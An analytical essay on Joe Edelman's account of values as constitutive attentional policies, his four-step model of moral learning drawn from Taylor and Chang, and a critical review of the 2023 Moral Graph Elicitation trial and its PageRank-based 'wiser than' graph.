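# Joe Edelman on moral learning and when one value is wiser than another

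## What does Edelman mean by a value, and by moral learning?

Joe Edelman is a philosopher and entrepreneur who works on describing human values precisely enough to build software, markets and AI systems around them. He thinks that some changes in a person's values make them wiser while others are only changes of interest, and that people can often tell the difference. In *Joe Edelman on Full-Stack AI Alignment*, an episode of The Jim Rutt Show, Jim Rutt credited him with coining "time well spent" as a measure for online services and with co-founding what is now the Center for Humane Technology with Tristan Harris and others. Edelman later co-founded the Meaning Alignment Institute, a non-profit that studies how to align AI and the institutions around it with what people value.

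Anyone with that aim has to decide what to do when people's values differ. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, reject both voting and averaging. They argue that values belong to contexts, so a single person in a city needs different values from a parent in a family of twelve. They also argue that people's values improve as people meet new situations and notice things they had overlooked, and that averaging discards this learning. An average would select "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge". This objection to averaging holds only if some later values are better than the earlier ones, and if somebody can say which. So Edelman needs to explain what a value is, and then how one can improve.

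### From criteria to values cards

The definition starts from Charles Taylor, a Canadian philosopher who argued that people use values as a language for evaluating their options, so that one looks noble and another mundane. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman follow Taylor and first define values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". Suppose someone is choosing a restaurant in which to reconnect with a dear friend. They want a place that is open and that allows the intimacy they value in the friendship. Both are criteria, but only intimacy counts as a value, because the person wants to honour it for its own sake, while being open matters only because they couldn't use a closed restaurant.

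In *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, Edelman (2021) describes choosing something witty to say to colleagues. Before he picks one remark over another, or over silence, he has already spent a while looking for witty things to say. The decision to look for them produced the options he is now choosing between, and he thinks it reveals more about him than the final pick does. He calls a standing decision of this kind an attentional policy. Such policies compete because nobody can attend to everything. A speaker hunting for a good line has little attention left for whether the words are kind, precise, or humble. Edelman therefore thinks people's attentional policies are a better guide to their real priorities than a list of the virtues they admire.

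Many attentional policies have nothing to do with values. A driver watches the road to avoid crashing, and an employee speaks carefully because the boss fires anyone who doesn't. Edelman calls the reasoning in these cases instrumental, since it weighs benefits and drawbacks in pursuit of some result. He contrasts it with his own decision to be more honest with friends. After he told one of them about a struggle, the relationship felt closer, he found it easier to think of what to say, and the friend was unexpectedly helpful. He took these as evidence that honesty is part of a good friendship, at least for him, rather than adding them up as benefits. This is a constitutive judgement, which is about parts and wholes, whereas the driver's judgement is about cause and effect. A policy adopted on that basis is a constitutive attentional policy, meaning that the person considers attending to this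 thing to be part of living well.

To tell an instrumental policy from a constitutive one, Edelman proposes asking the person why the policy is wise in that context. A short list of reasons that all point to one outcome, such as keeping a job, suggests an instrumental policy. Diffuse reasons, along with a sense of having only begun to discover the benefits, suggest a constitutive one. The interviewer can then ask whether the employee would happily attend to something else if careful speech had no bearing on who gets fired, or would let a clone do the attending for them. The interviewer can also check whether the person is partly watching for the result while following the policy. Edelman reports from his own interviews that these signs almost always coincide, but he gives no figures, and the appendix meant for a sample transcript held only a placeholder in the 2021 draft.

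The distinction between instrumental and intrinsic values is less sharp than the examples of the driver and the friend suggest. In Clearer Thinking's *Aligning society with our deepest values and sources of meaning* (2024), Edelman told the host, Spencer Greenberg, that the difference is "a bit of a spectrum" and put having a spouse somewhere in the middle. In his view, a person actually values a set of ways of relating to someone, and a life partner is in practice the best way to have them all together. Klingefjord and colleagues also concede that the distinction is vague, and they leave its defence to others. Many cases are clear enough for the definition to be useful, but in borderline cases the result will probably depend a good deal on how the interviewer asks the question.

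In the 2024 definition, a value is a set of constitutive attentional policies that a person often uses together when making a certain kind of choice. A values card records a value as a title, a short instruction and a list of things to attend to.

The format matters because an ordinary value word can cover several different values. Klingefjord and colleagues give three cards that might all be called honesty. Someone who holds "Epistemic Humility" attends to doubts about their own claim, the limits of the methods behind it, and where fact ends and speculation starts. Someone who holds "Honest Exchange" attends to how the listener could misread the words, which phrasing would prevent that, and where there is an opening for the listener to share what they know. Someone who holds "Embodied Authenticity" attends to sensations of openness or constriction in the body, and to chances to speak from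 the heart even when that feels risky. A scientist could hedge every sentence well without ever doing what the third card describes. Two people who both say they value honesty may therefore mean very different things by it, and a vote for "honesty" would hide the difference.

### What the definition leaves out

Klingefjord and colleagues contrast values with things people commonly confuse with them. Their example, which they later put to participants in their study, is a Christian girl who is considering an abortion and asks a chatbot what she should do.

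| | Preference | Rule | Value, in the loose sense | Value, as a criterion of choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | Leftist abortion policies | "Pro-choice" | Freedom, agency | Can I encourage her to choose for herself, without an agenda of my own? |
| Right-leaning | Rightist abortion policies | "Follow the word of the religious leader" | Authority, tradition | Can I help her find people with more life experience who can give her perspective? |

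Only the entries in the last column would help a person or a chatbot decide what to say next. They are also much easier to hold at the same time, because an adviser could do both in one conversation.

A preference ranks options but doesn't show why the person ranks them that way. Edelman imagines Janet, who takes a job at a company called Soulcrushingjobs.com because her children need to eat, and who also believes in taking responsibility for her family. Her choice alone doesn't show whether it expresses that value, so Edelman would look at how she searched. If she was looking for ways to take responsibility, she will have found a wide variety of them and chosen the job by her values. If she was looking for any job at all, her list will be narrow, and her real preference is for a situation in which she had better choices. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025)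 likewise object that when someone puts career ahead of relationships, the data look the same whether the cause is ambition or social pressure.

Rules and slogans fail for a different reason: they are mostly about other people. On the podcast Edelman separated "sources of meaning", the ways a person wants to live, from the banner terms of political fights and the norms that people want everyone to follow. He thinks sources of meaning often lie underneath the other two. His example was "My Body, My Choice". He suggested that part of what lies behind it is that people know things about their own lives that nobody else knows, and that they grow by wrestling with their own decisions. Greenberg observed that this version drops the conclusion about abortion, and Edelman agreed and said that mattered. The omission lets opponents of abortion accept the rephrased value, but it also means that accepting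 it doesn't commit them to anything about abortion.

Edelman's definition excludes some things that people would normally call values. Greenberg raised the example of longevity. Some people find the thought of their own instant, painless death horrible, while others would mind only the effect on those left behind, and he took this to be a fundamental difference. Edelman doubted that it was a difference in values, because he couldn't find a choice in it that the person would find meaningful, such as a choice to be honest or courageous. He insists on such choices because they let him check what people claim about themselves. This is a reasonable method, but it means that his claim that people agree about values far more than about politics is about values in this narrow sense.

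### Moral learning in four steps

If values are policies that people adopt, people can also replace them. Edelman calls this moral learning and describes it in four steps. A person starts with a working set of values. A challenging situation shows that these values are inadequate. The person then learns, often through emotion, and ends up with a new set that they recognise as better. Edelman says Taylor, Ruth Chang and David Velleman broadly share this theory, but grants that each philosopher would probably dispute parts of it.

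A person's working set contains the values they have adopted for the situations they regularly face. It is smaller than the set of values they could name or admire in others. Most of it is subconscious, and few people could list it, but it comes out when they explain why they did something. Edelman draws on Velleman, an American philosopher of action, for the claim that values and reasons are more than stories people make up afterwards. Velleman describes a person walking up Fifth Avenue who suddenly can't remember why. They know where they are, but they stop because, without a reason, they no longer know if they are going home, catching a bus or taking a stroll. Edelman concludes that people are uncomfortable acting without reasons, and he traces most reasons back, in one or more steps, to a value. He also takes from Velleman the argument that people have values because individuals need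 them to make stable plans and communities need them to coordinate.

The working set serves a person less well when their life changes. Edelman's example on the podcast was someone who starts interviewing people for a show. They form a first idea of what a good interviewer is and do well with it, but begin to sense another possibility that they can't yet grasp. Then, perhaps by accident, they record an episode in a different style and realise that this is closer to what being a good host means to them. Others hear it and adopt it. Edelman called the process "akin to science", with a state of the art for each person and for humanity as a whole. The comparison is loose in one important way, since the host's own sense that the new way is better takes the place of an experimental result.

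Emotions often alert people to the problem. Edelman cites the philosopher Christine Tappolet, who defends the view that emotions are a kind of perception of value. He develops his own version in "Emotions, Values, and Wisdom", a chapter of his online textbook *Values-Based Data Science & Design*. He writes that every feeling is a reminder of something important. Anger means that something important is blocked, fear that it is under threat, and shame that the person has not been living up to it. A negative feeling usually marks a conflict between values that the person has yet to think through. Someone who was trying to be effective and forgot that they also care about being kind may feel embarrassed. The embarrassment prompts them to ask whether they can be both, and whether they really believe in being effective or kindness always matters more to them. People may not reach these questions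 if they repress the feeling, vent it without taking it seriously, or see what it is about but avoid the conflict.

Two episodes from the same chapter show the whole sequence. Edelman used to try to be liked, but he noticed that this made him tense and fake, which clashed with his wish to be at ease. Feeling appalled and embarrassed helped him give it up and try to be authentic and caring instead. Later he caught himself being uncaring while he pushed groups to get things done. Frustration and confusion led him to see effectiveness as fostering capacity in himself and others. He says he could let go of each old value because he had corrected a mistake, first about what relationships are for and then about what teams are for.

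Some of his examples fit less well. In the 2021 paper Edelman recalls that he once chose colleagues for their brilliance, efficacy and shared sense of play. One day he noticed that he and one colleague were both excited to take part in the same long-term trends, and he began to look for that first. He says he gained a value, and by his definition he did. But nothing in the story shows that choosing for brilliance or play had worked badly. He may have learned what he had wanted from a team all along, or he may have come to want something else.

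Edelman acknowledges that the model is idealised. People's actual thinking only roughly follows the four steps, and the model leaves out biological drives, habits and the many decisions that circumstances force on people. It also covers only how people come to have better values, not how they use those values to choose. Edelman expects the objection that emotions differ between cultures, and answers that Velleman has made a good case for universality. But as Edelman summarises it, Velleman's case is that individuals and communities everywhere would need values and reasons. That could be true even if shame or anger worked quite differently from place to place, so it doesn't seem to answer the objection about emotions.

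The four steps do not by themselves distinguish learning from changes that only look like it. Edelman and colleagues want to separate a change that someone would endorse on reflection from deterioration or drift under outside pressure or manipulation. Yet someone slowly worn down by a group may also sincerely report that their new values are better. Edelman therefore needs a test of the change itself that other people can apply. Klingefjord and colleagues collect those people's judgements in a moral graph, a network whose points are values and whose arrows record agreement that one value is wiser than another in a given context.

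## When does a change of values count as a gain in wisdom?

Edelman takes the core of his test from Charles Taylor's reply to moral scepticism. In *Explanation and Practical Reason*, Taylor (1989) argues that people rarely need to prove their premises to settle a moral disagreement by reason, though many people think reason can't settle one when the two sides start from different premises and neither can prove its own. They need to know only whether they would understand things better if they moved from the view they hold, X, to some other view, Y. Y may also turn out to be wrong, and a later view may replace it, but someone who holds X would still do better to move. Klingefjord and colleagues call such a move an epistemic gain, a term they take from Taylor's book *Sources of the Self*, also from 1989.

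### How Taylor shows that a move is a gain

Taylor begins with the history of science. Followers of Aristotle held that nothing moves without a mover, so they looked in vain for whatever kept pushing a cannonball after it left the cannon. Galileo and his successors stopped treating continued motion as something that needs a cause. Their theory fits the facts better, and Taylor, following the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, adds that it also explains why the Aristotelians were stuck. Nobody could argue as convincingly that a follower of Galileo who went back to Aristotle would understand more.

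Sometimes the losing side sees nothing wrong with its view by its own standards. Scholars before Galileo wanted to understand humanity's place in a meaningful cosmos, and they regarded practical know-how as a lower kind of enquiry that would never get far. They had no way to explain its later success. Taylor sees a similar pattern in attitudes to cruelty. The people who approved of torturing a parricide to death in the mid-eighteenth century already thought that pain was bad, but they also believed that the crime had upset a cosmic order that only a gruesome punishment could restore. Once people gave up that belief, they had much less reason to override the badness of pain. Taylor counts this as one rational ground for modern humanitarianism, and allows that there were other causes too.

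In these cases someone compares how two views perform and concludes that the move was a gain. Taylor thinks people can also start from knowing that the move was a gain and conclude that the new view is better. If they know they have removed a contradiction, cleared up a confusion or noticed something relevant they had ignored, they can trust the new view because of how they reached it. Suppose someone walks into a classroom and seems to see a pink elephant with yellow polka dots. They rub their eyes, look again carefully, and still see it. An elephant is as unlikely as before, but they rightly trust the second look because they know that looking carefully reduces error.

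This last kind of argument is the closest to Edelman's test, and Taylor illustrates it with a boy he calls Pete. Pete screams at his parents, is arrogant towards his younger siblings, and feels resentful and unhappy all the time. His parents tell a social worker that he seems to feel cheated of his rights, and after things improve, Pete describes his old feelings the same way. He had vaguely felt that the family owed him more because he was the eldest, and he resented not getting it. He would never have agreed to that as a principle, and he rejects it once he sees that he had been acting on it. He is confident that his new view of what family members owe each other is moral growth, because his old belief could survive only as long as he didn't see clearly what it was.

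Taylor stipulates that Pete is confused. If Pete had openly believed that eldest children deserve more, and still believed it after thinking it over, nobody could have changed his mind just by pointing the belief out to him. Taylor admits that reasoning can't persuade someone who clear-headedly rejects a basic premise, but he doubts that there are many such people. Even the Nazis, he observes, didn't openly attack the ban on murder but made excuses, such as that their victims were not really of the same species. With most people, then, a parent or friend can hope to offer an interpretation that the person will recognise as true of themselves, and Taylor thinks this is the most common form of practical reasoning. Renahan (2013), in *From Authenticity to Accountability*, objects that Taylor credits people with a kind of clairvoyance about themselves.

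### When two values conflict

A person can also fully understand two values and still not know how to act when they conflict. Someone who wants to be both honest and tactful, for instance, may not know what to say. For such cases, Edelman draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang. In *All Things Considered*, Chang (2004) asks how anyone can judge one option better overall when it is better in some respects and worse in others. She answers that the person relies on a more comprehensive value, which has the competing values as parts and determines how much each one matters in the circumstances. For example, a committee can compare an original philosopher with a historically sensitive one because both qualities are parts of philosophical talent.

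Chang thinks the obvious alternative, that values combine by themselves much as gravity and electromagnetism do, leaves too much unexplained. To a diner with twenty dollars, the low price of a grilled cheese sandwich matters a good deal against the healthiness of the broccoli. With thirty dollars it matters a little less, and with fifty less again. If values combined by themselves, how much the price matters at each budget would be a separate basic fact.

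Appealing to a purpose, such as hiring the best philosopher, doesn't help much either, because the committee still has to know what makes a philosopher good. That knowledge couldn't be just a list of weightings, because two members can agree on what they are looking for and still disagree about how much originality should count. A fixed list would already settle that question. Chang claims only that her view deserves to be taken seriously, and *Problematic Arguments For Comprehensive Values* disputes her case for it.

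Edelman and colleagues suggest that respect for the other person might be a more comprehensive value than honesty or tact. Suppose a friend asks what you thought of their book. If it is still a draft, respect favours telling them about the weak middle chapters, since your friend can fix those chapters and would want the chance. If they ask at the launch party, respect probably favours talking about what you liked. Honesty and tact count both times, and respect explains why their weights differ. A rule such as "be honest before publication and tactful afterwards" would give the same two answers, but it wouldn't help if a friend asked at the party because they were about to start a sequel.

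Chang describes a judgement someone makes at one time, and Edelman turns it into a step in learning. On his view, a person begins with honesty and tact as separate values, gets stuck, and finds a balancing value to live by from then on. They may have to put it into words themselves. Chang holds that many comprehensive values have no name, and in *Putting Together Morality and Well-Being* she adds that people easily overlook the nameless ones that join moral concerns with self-interest. Writing a values card would at least give such a value a name.

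### The 2024 definition

Klingefjord and colleagues combine Taylor's idea with Chang's. In their definition, a person *p* considers value *A* wiser than value *B* for a context *c* if *p*, having learned to choose by *A*, no longer needs *B* in *c*, and if there is a suitable reason for this, such as that *A* clarified what really mattered about *B* or balanced *B* well enough with other important values. They chose the word "wiser" because they think it gives most people the right intuitions about the comparison.

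The definition covers what it means for someone to *consider* one value wiser than another, but not whether they are right, so two people could satisfy it while moving in opposite directions between the same two values. Elsewhere in the same paper, Klingefjord and colleagues describe a wiser value from the outside, as one that addresses an error or omission in another, such that many people would think a person who moved to it had learned something. The personal and outside judgements can conflict, since a convert may feel much wiser while all their friends think the opposite. Klingefjord and colleagues use vote counts to get from personal judgements to shared ones.

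Each comparison also holds only for one context. A doctor who used to value bluntness might learn to give frightened patients bad news by attending to what they can take in, and realise that this is what she had wanted bluntness to achieve. She would no longer need bluntness at the bedside, but she may still need it in the operating theatre, where a colleague has seconds to react.

No longer needing the old value would be a weak condition by itself, because someone who simply stops caring about honesty doesn't need it any more either. The definition therefore depends mostly on the reason for the change, but it is loose about which reasons count. Klingefjord and colleagues introduce their two reasons with "e.g." and don't say what else would qualify. Correcting an error or omission presumably would, given their other description. Not needing a value is also different from thinking it worthless.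 Someone who chooses by respect still cares about honesty, which is part of respect, but no longer consults it separately or wonders if it outranks tact.

### Doing without an ultimate rule

Klingefjord and colleagues say their definition lets them approach morality without a final justification, such as Kant's categorical imperative or a rule to maximise pleasure. They describe a gain in wisdom as a "locally-justified transition" from one set of values and contexts to another. A hedonist would compare discipline with curiosity by asking which produces more pleasure, but would first need to defend pleasure as the ultimate standard. Pete, by contrast, doesn't need a theory of family duty to see that he was acting on a belief he rejects.

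Taylor argues that this can do more than tidy up the values people already have, because people are often committed to more than they admit. He is answering a worry he finds, in one version, in John Stuart Mill, who thought that moral views based on intuition could never be revised, whereas the principle of utility allowed for endless improvement. Opponents of equal status for women, for example, could hardly deny that women were human beings, so they had to argue that equality would be right if only women were not weaker, or if only the order of things allowed it. Their critics could test these excuses, and many of them failed. Taylor doesn't claim that argument alone changed women's position, but he thinks it made the old one steadily harder to defend.

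For single steps like these, the claim to need no ultimate rule seems right, though it assumes that clarity is better than confusion, which few people would dispute. The larger limitation is that local comparisons alone can't rank two values if they share no relevant aim and no known value balances them. Klingefjord and colleagues accept this, and call a move between two such values a shift in focus.

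### Discipline, curiosity and family life

Their example comes from a question they asked participants in their study. A parent's ten-year-old son refuses to do his homework and spends all his time at the computer, and the parent asks how to make him behave. The answers included values about instilling discipline, igniting curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment.

Participants judged the move from discipline to curiosity to be a gain in wisdom when motivation was the issue. Klingefjord and colleagues explain that both values point towards the same good, such as a sense of achievement, and that curiosity reaches it more effectively. Someone who made the move would probably say that it clarified what they had cared about all along. According to the values cards, a person who values discipline attends to role models who embody it, strategies for instilling it, and the sense of achievement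 that disciplined action brings. After the move, they find role models among curious people who went on to achieve great things. They guide the child towards his passions instead of looking for ways to keep him to a routine, and they expect him to find the results more fulfilling.

This account of the change is detailed, but it has two weaknesses. First, the curiosity card doesn't mention achievement. It directs attention to moments when a person's eyes light up, signs of genuine curiosity, and chances to guide the person towards their passions. GPT-4, the language model that wrote up the comparison, added the link to achievement. Second, saying that curiosity is wiser because it drives achievement more powerfully sounds like a claim about cause and effect, which researchers could test on children and homework. Values in Edelman's sense are supposed to be more than means to a result. He could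 answer that absorption in a subject is part of any achievement worth having, but that is a different reason from effectiveness, and the write-up contains some of both.

Participants saw no such relation between curiosity and a healthy family environment. They thought both were important, and there was no obvious balancing value that a parent could use to decide when each applies and why. A parent who moved from one to the other would be deciding that a different good mattered to them. They might have excellent reasons, for instance that every evening at home had become a fight, but they wouldn't have discovered that family harmony was what they had wanted from curiosity.

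Whether a change counts as a gain in wisdom depends on how broadly one describes the good that the two values share. If that good is a sense of achievement, it connects discipline with curiosity but not with family life. "Helping the child to flourish" would connect all three, and a good storyteller could then present the shift in focus as a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues give no rule for how specific the shared good must be. The detail in the cards is probably the best protection against such stories. If a new value really clarifies an old one, the person should be able to say what became of each thing they used to attend to, as with the role models and strategies above, and they can't do that just by naming a vague common purpose.

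### What Edelman changes in Taylor's account

Like Taylor, Edelman is modest about final answers and thinks that the way someone came to a new view can show that it is better, but he changes what people compare. In another of Taylor's examples, Joe isn't sure whether he loves Anne, because he resents her and has confusedly assumed that nobody can love and resent the same person. When he sees that people can, he realises that he certainly loves her. Joe has corrected a belief about himself, but his values may not have changed. Under the 2024 definition, people compare sets of things to attend to. Discipline can only be too narrow or a poor way of getting what the person wanted from it, not false as Joe's assumption was. With Chang's balancing values, there may have been no mistake to correct.

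The 2024 definition also lacks the check Taylor applies to Galileo and Aristotle, which is whether the move from one view to the other makes sense in only one direction. Taylor doesn't require this check for every gain, and in Pete's case he relies only on the removal of the confusion. But it would have been useful for the parenting example. Someone who always followed their curiosity might start a dozen projects, finish none of them, and then discover that the achievement they had wanted came only with discipline. This story seems about as convincing as the one in which discipline gives way to curiosity. Klingefjord and colleagues could reply that the two stories belong to different contexts, one about getting interested and the other about finishing. That is plausible, but then judging which value is wiser depends heavily on how finely someone divides the contexts.

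The two accounts also differ in how much depends on the person's own verdict. Taylor calls it an "epistemic gain" to see one's own society as one among many possible ones. He grants that people who come to see this may be unhappier and may lose something valuable, but he still thinks they were blind before. He is willing to call a change a gain on grounds that they might not welcome. Edelman relies much more on what people themselves come to consider wiser.

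### Endorsed change and drift

In December 2025, Edelman and colleagues restated the test as part of a proposal for "thick models of value", which are ways of representing values that make claims about how values are structured without deciding which ones people should hold. One way to do this is to accept something as a value only if it is a stepwise, demonstrable improvement on another, judged from the perspective of the person who holds it or, for shared norms, of the moral community. They give the same two grounds as before, that the new value addresses an error or omission in the old one or that it is more comprehensive than two conflicting values.

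Edelman and colleagues now also use the test to separate endorsed change from drift, which they say models based on preferences can't do. In such a model, even a society's turn against slavery looks like an arbitrary change of taste. They worry about online services and AI assistants that gradually reduce what people care about to something easier to measure. Someone who joined a social network to feel close to their friends may end up scrolling for hours, and the data will show only that they now prefer to scroll. Applying the test means asking what scrolling had clarified about closeness, or what it had balanced closeness against, and most people would struggle to answer.

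The test is less helpful when a change fails it. The parent who turns from curiosity to family life has not gained wisdom by this standard, but nobody would say they had been manipulated. A change that fails the test may be drift or a healthy shift in focus, and one would have to ask whether the person still endorses it after further thought to tell which. A skilled manipulator could influence that answer too. Edelman and colleagues list as an open question how to tell whether an AI system that helps people think through their values is giving them real moral assistance or subtly manipulating them.

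## How were people's judgements turned into "wiser than" links?

Klingefjord and colleagues first tried the test on the public in 2023, with a grant from OpenAI, and published their paper on the trial in March 2024. They recruited 500 Americans through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, and matched the sample to the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions a user might ask ChatGPT. One came from the Christian girl considering an abortion and another from the parent whose son wouldn't do his homework. The third was about what weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. The median participant took 15 minutes.

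The researchers call their method Moral Graph Elicitation. It uses a set of scenarios and a group of people to produce the contexts, values and links (directed edges) of a moral graph. A language model wrote the contexts, such as "when advising someone in distress", and the participants supplied the values and judged the links.

### The interview

GPT-4 interviewed each participant about what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. People often begin with a rule or a slogan, so the researchers told GPT-4 to ask what good thing the rule protects. It could also ask about a time when the participant had lived by the value, or about someone they admire for it. In each case it asked what the person had paid attention to. It then wrote a values card, which the participant could edit. In total, 97% of participants got a card.

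In the one interview that the researchers published in full, the participant began by calling abortion murder and saying that the girl should do what Jesus would want. When GPT-4 asked for a personal story, the participant remembered thinking they were pregnant at college. They would have had an abortion then, because they were mainly concerned about themselves. Now they try to consider how others would feel, and they look to the Bible. GPT-4 turned this into a card called "Religious Adherence", about helping users follow their religious beliefs. The participant objected that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate their own, and finally accepted the card "only with fellow Christians". The printed card doesn't include that limit. If the card entered the graph in that form, other people judged a broader value than the participant had accepted.

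Before showing a participant a new card, the software looked for an existing card that would direct a person's attention to the same things. If it found one, the participant saw that card instead and said how well it fitted. This left 85 distinct values, and 95% of participants said the shared version represented them well.

Participants also saw six cards, drawn from all three scenarios, and chose the ones that would be wise to use in their own scenario. They chose cards from their own scenario 38.2% of the time and cards from the other two 38.3%. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values generalise to new situations. But the software had picked the six cards for their closeness to the participant's own value, and so had already excluded many of the cards least likely to fit.

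### The transition stories

To find out how the values relate, GPT-4 first grouped values that might be more or less wise versions of each other. It then wrote transition stories, each about a fictional person who moves from one value to another. Before writing a story, it answered three questions:

1. What were both values really about?
2. What was clarified about the first value?
3. How did each attentional policy on the old card change?

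The questions follow the 2024 definition closely. For the move from discipline to curiosity, GPT-4 worked through the change policy by policy, but participants saw only the two cards and the finished story. In the story, the narrator used to think that discipline was the key to success and stuck to routines, but often felt exhausted and uninspired. After a chat with a friend about astronomy led to hours of absorbed reading, the narrator realised that curiosity could bring growth and achievement in a more enjoyable and sustainable way. The story is about an adult's hobby, although the scenario concerned a ten-year-old's homework. It also leaves out most of the reasoning that would have helped participants check whether the new value really replaced the old one.

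Each participant read three stories that the software chose for their relevance to the participant's own value. After each story, the participant was asked whether the person in it had become wiser.

The researchers didn't ask which value people preferred, because a preference wouldn't show whether one value clarifies or balances another. A participant might prefer their own value and still recognise that the person in the story had understood something.

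In August 2023, the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* proposed asking participants whether another value was more comprehensive than their own, so that considering it alone would be enough. The final question used "wiser" instead, which is easier to understand, but people may have taken the word in its everyday sense. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this. They wrote their prompts so that each change would sound like the kind of gain they meant, but they say only that this made the intended reading more likely.

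### When a link counts as an edge

In the 2024 paper, two values get a link if a majority of participants agree that one is wiser than the other in a given context. The first account of the trial, the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* from October 2023, describes a stricter rule. The institute discarded a link if a substantial minority thought it should point the other way, or if the answers were too scattered overall.

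The two accounts also describe different answer options. The 2023 version has four: the person became wiser, the person became less wise, the two values are unrelated or parallel concerns, or the participant is unsure. The 2024 version has only "yes", "no" and "not sure". Without the "unrelated or parallel" option, a "no" could mean either that the person in the story had become less wise or that they had merely turned to a different good, and the researchers couldn't tell which.

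Of 71 candidate links with enough votes to consider, the Meaning Alignment Institute dropped only 2 because people disagreed about direction. The final graph in the 2024 paper has 100 links, and the paper doesn't explain the increase. The looser majority rule and a lower minimum number of votes may each explain some of the difference. The researchers also found one small cycle, where following the links leads back to the starting value, and they ignored its links when ranking the values.

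The institute also reports many cases in which a Republican and a Democrat proposed different values and then both judged a third value to be wiser than their own. This is encouraging, and averaging would have missed it. But GPT-4 chose which pairs to compare and wrote the stories that linked them, so some of the order in the graph may come from GPT-4. For the same reason, we can't infer from 2 disputed edges out of 71 how often people's values conflict in general.

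A single edge is also weak evidence of what Americans think about the two values it connects, because few judgements were behind it. With three stories each, 500 people can give at most 1,500 judgements, which is about 15 per edge, and fewer if some went to pairs that never became edges. Even if the public were evenly split between "yes" and "no" on every pair, about one pair in seventeen would get 11 or more "yes" answers out of 15 by chance.

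### Ranking values along a chain

Each edge compares only two values. To find which value is wisest overall in a context, so that a chatbot can follow it, Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, the method Google's founders and their colleagues developed for ranking web pages. A page ranks highly if other highly ranked pages link to it. In a moral graph, each value passes part of its score along its edges to the values that people judged wiser. The researchers compare this to filling a job by asking everyone for the best person they know and following the referrals, instead of asking everyone to vote for a candidate.

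The trial produced chains of this kind. Participants thought ChatGPT would do better to help people find mentors or explore their options (A) than to give them a bulleted list of viewpoints (B). They thought it wiser still to help people think critically about those viewpoints (D). If these were the only values in the graph, A and D would each have won one comparison, so counting wins would leave them tied.

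PageRank breaks the tie. The scores below are illustrative, not results from the trial. They assume the usual damping factor of 0.85, so each value passes 85% of its score along its arrows and the other 15% is divided equally among all three values. D has no outgoing arrows, so its whole score is spread evenly.

| Value | Comparisons won | What it receives | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | The basic share that every value gets | 0.18 |
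| A | 1 | The basic share, plus 85% of B's score | 0.34 |
| D | 1 | The basic share, plus 85% of A's score | 0.47 |

D leads because people judged it wiser than A, which had been judged wiser than B. The people who judged A wiser than B in effect voted for D.

The Meaning Alignment Institute defended such indirect votes before the trial. If Alice thinks Betty's value is wiser than her own, and Betty thinks the same of Carla's, then Alice has endorsed Betty's judgement in this area, so it seems fair to count her as supporting Carla's value too. The institute saw a trade-off, because counting only direct votes would be easier to defend as democratic, and it suggested an adjustable limit on how far up a chain to count. But the argument fits the original plan, in which people compared other values with their own, better than it fits the trial. In the trial, participants judged fictional people,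 and those who ranked Carla's value above Betty's may not have included Betty or anyone who shared her value. Alice may therefore have endorsed Betty's value without endorsing the judgement of the people who ranked Carla's above it.

PageRank also gives a value a higher score when more values sit below it. If the same graph contained a value X that had been judged wiser than five others, none of which had been judged wiser than anything, X's score would be about twice D's. A value could therefore come first partly because participants happened to write many weaker cards on the same theme.

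Klingefjord and colleagues looked for evidence that the ranking brings out relevant experience. They used a prompt to find abortion interviews in which the participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. These 60 interviews had produced 20 different values. The most common, "Informed Autonomy", came up in 22% of the interviews. As the researchers added edges from more participants, this value rose to the top of the PageRank order, while its position by direct votes fell slightly.

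This is what they had hoped for, since nobody had decided in advance who counted as an expert. But they chart only one value in one scenario, which is too little to support the claim in their abstract that expert values "often" rise to the top. Most of the women with this experience expressed some other value. The paper also doesn't show whether these women expressed "Informed Autonomy" more often than everyone else, so the value's rise may have had little to do with experience.

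### What participants endorsed

After the trial, the researchers showed participants their own value beside two neighbours in the finished graph, one that others had judged wiser and one less wise. 89% agreed that their value was in a fair position. In an appendix, however, the researchers describe the same 89% as the share of cases in which people with a less wise value endorsed the winning value over their own. Edelman and colleagues later gave a third version, in which 89% agreed that both the process and its output were fair.

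The survey question supports only the first reading. A participant can think that their value was fairly placed, given how people voted, and still believe that the voters were wrong. But Klingefjord and colleagues rely on the stronger reading later in the paper, when they suggest that people could check the moral reasoning of an AI system wiser than themselves. Their evidence is that participants endorsed values wiser than their own.

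About 70% of participants also said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75% said they had gained respect for the other participants. For comparison, the researchers ran two studies with 300 people each on Pol.is, a platform where people vote on one another's short statements. One repeated an exercise in which Anthropic had collected public input on rules for a chatbot, and the other used the abortion scenario. Moral Graph Elicitation scored higher than Pol.is on every question the researchers considered relevant to legitimacy. But nobody in the trial had used a chatbot trained on the graph, and the Meaning Alignment Institute expected satisfaction to fall once a graph had consequences that some people disliked.

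### Later graphs and models

After the trial, the institute planned a graph with 100 scenarios instead of three and participants from around the world. It estimated that gathering the participants and running the software would cost $50,000. In 2024, Klingefjord and colleagues wrote that they were already fine-tuning a model on a new, larger graph and would soon know whether users preferred the model. In an undated list of projects, the Meaning Alignment Institute calls this graph a "large-scale synthetic moral graph", so a language model, rather than new participants, was probably meant to supply the values and links. In *Wise AI*, a grant proposal for the work, Klingefjord promised an open-source model, a dataset and an academic paper within four to six months.

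The Meaning Alignment Institute did release the model and its datasets in 2024. *WiseLLama-8B* is a version of Meta's small Llama 3.1 model, trained on artificial conversations about harmful, heavy or exploratory questions. For each question, the institute used a chain of prompts to work out what would be worth attending to in the user's situation. The model learned to tag the parts of its answer that each consideration had inspired. The institute mentions no human votes or "wiser than" links in its description of the training, and says that no paper accompanies the model. WiseLLama-8B therefore shows that developers can build attentional policies into a model's answers, but it doesn't test whether people's judgements about wisdom make those answers better.

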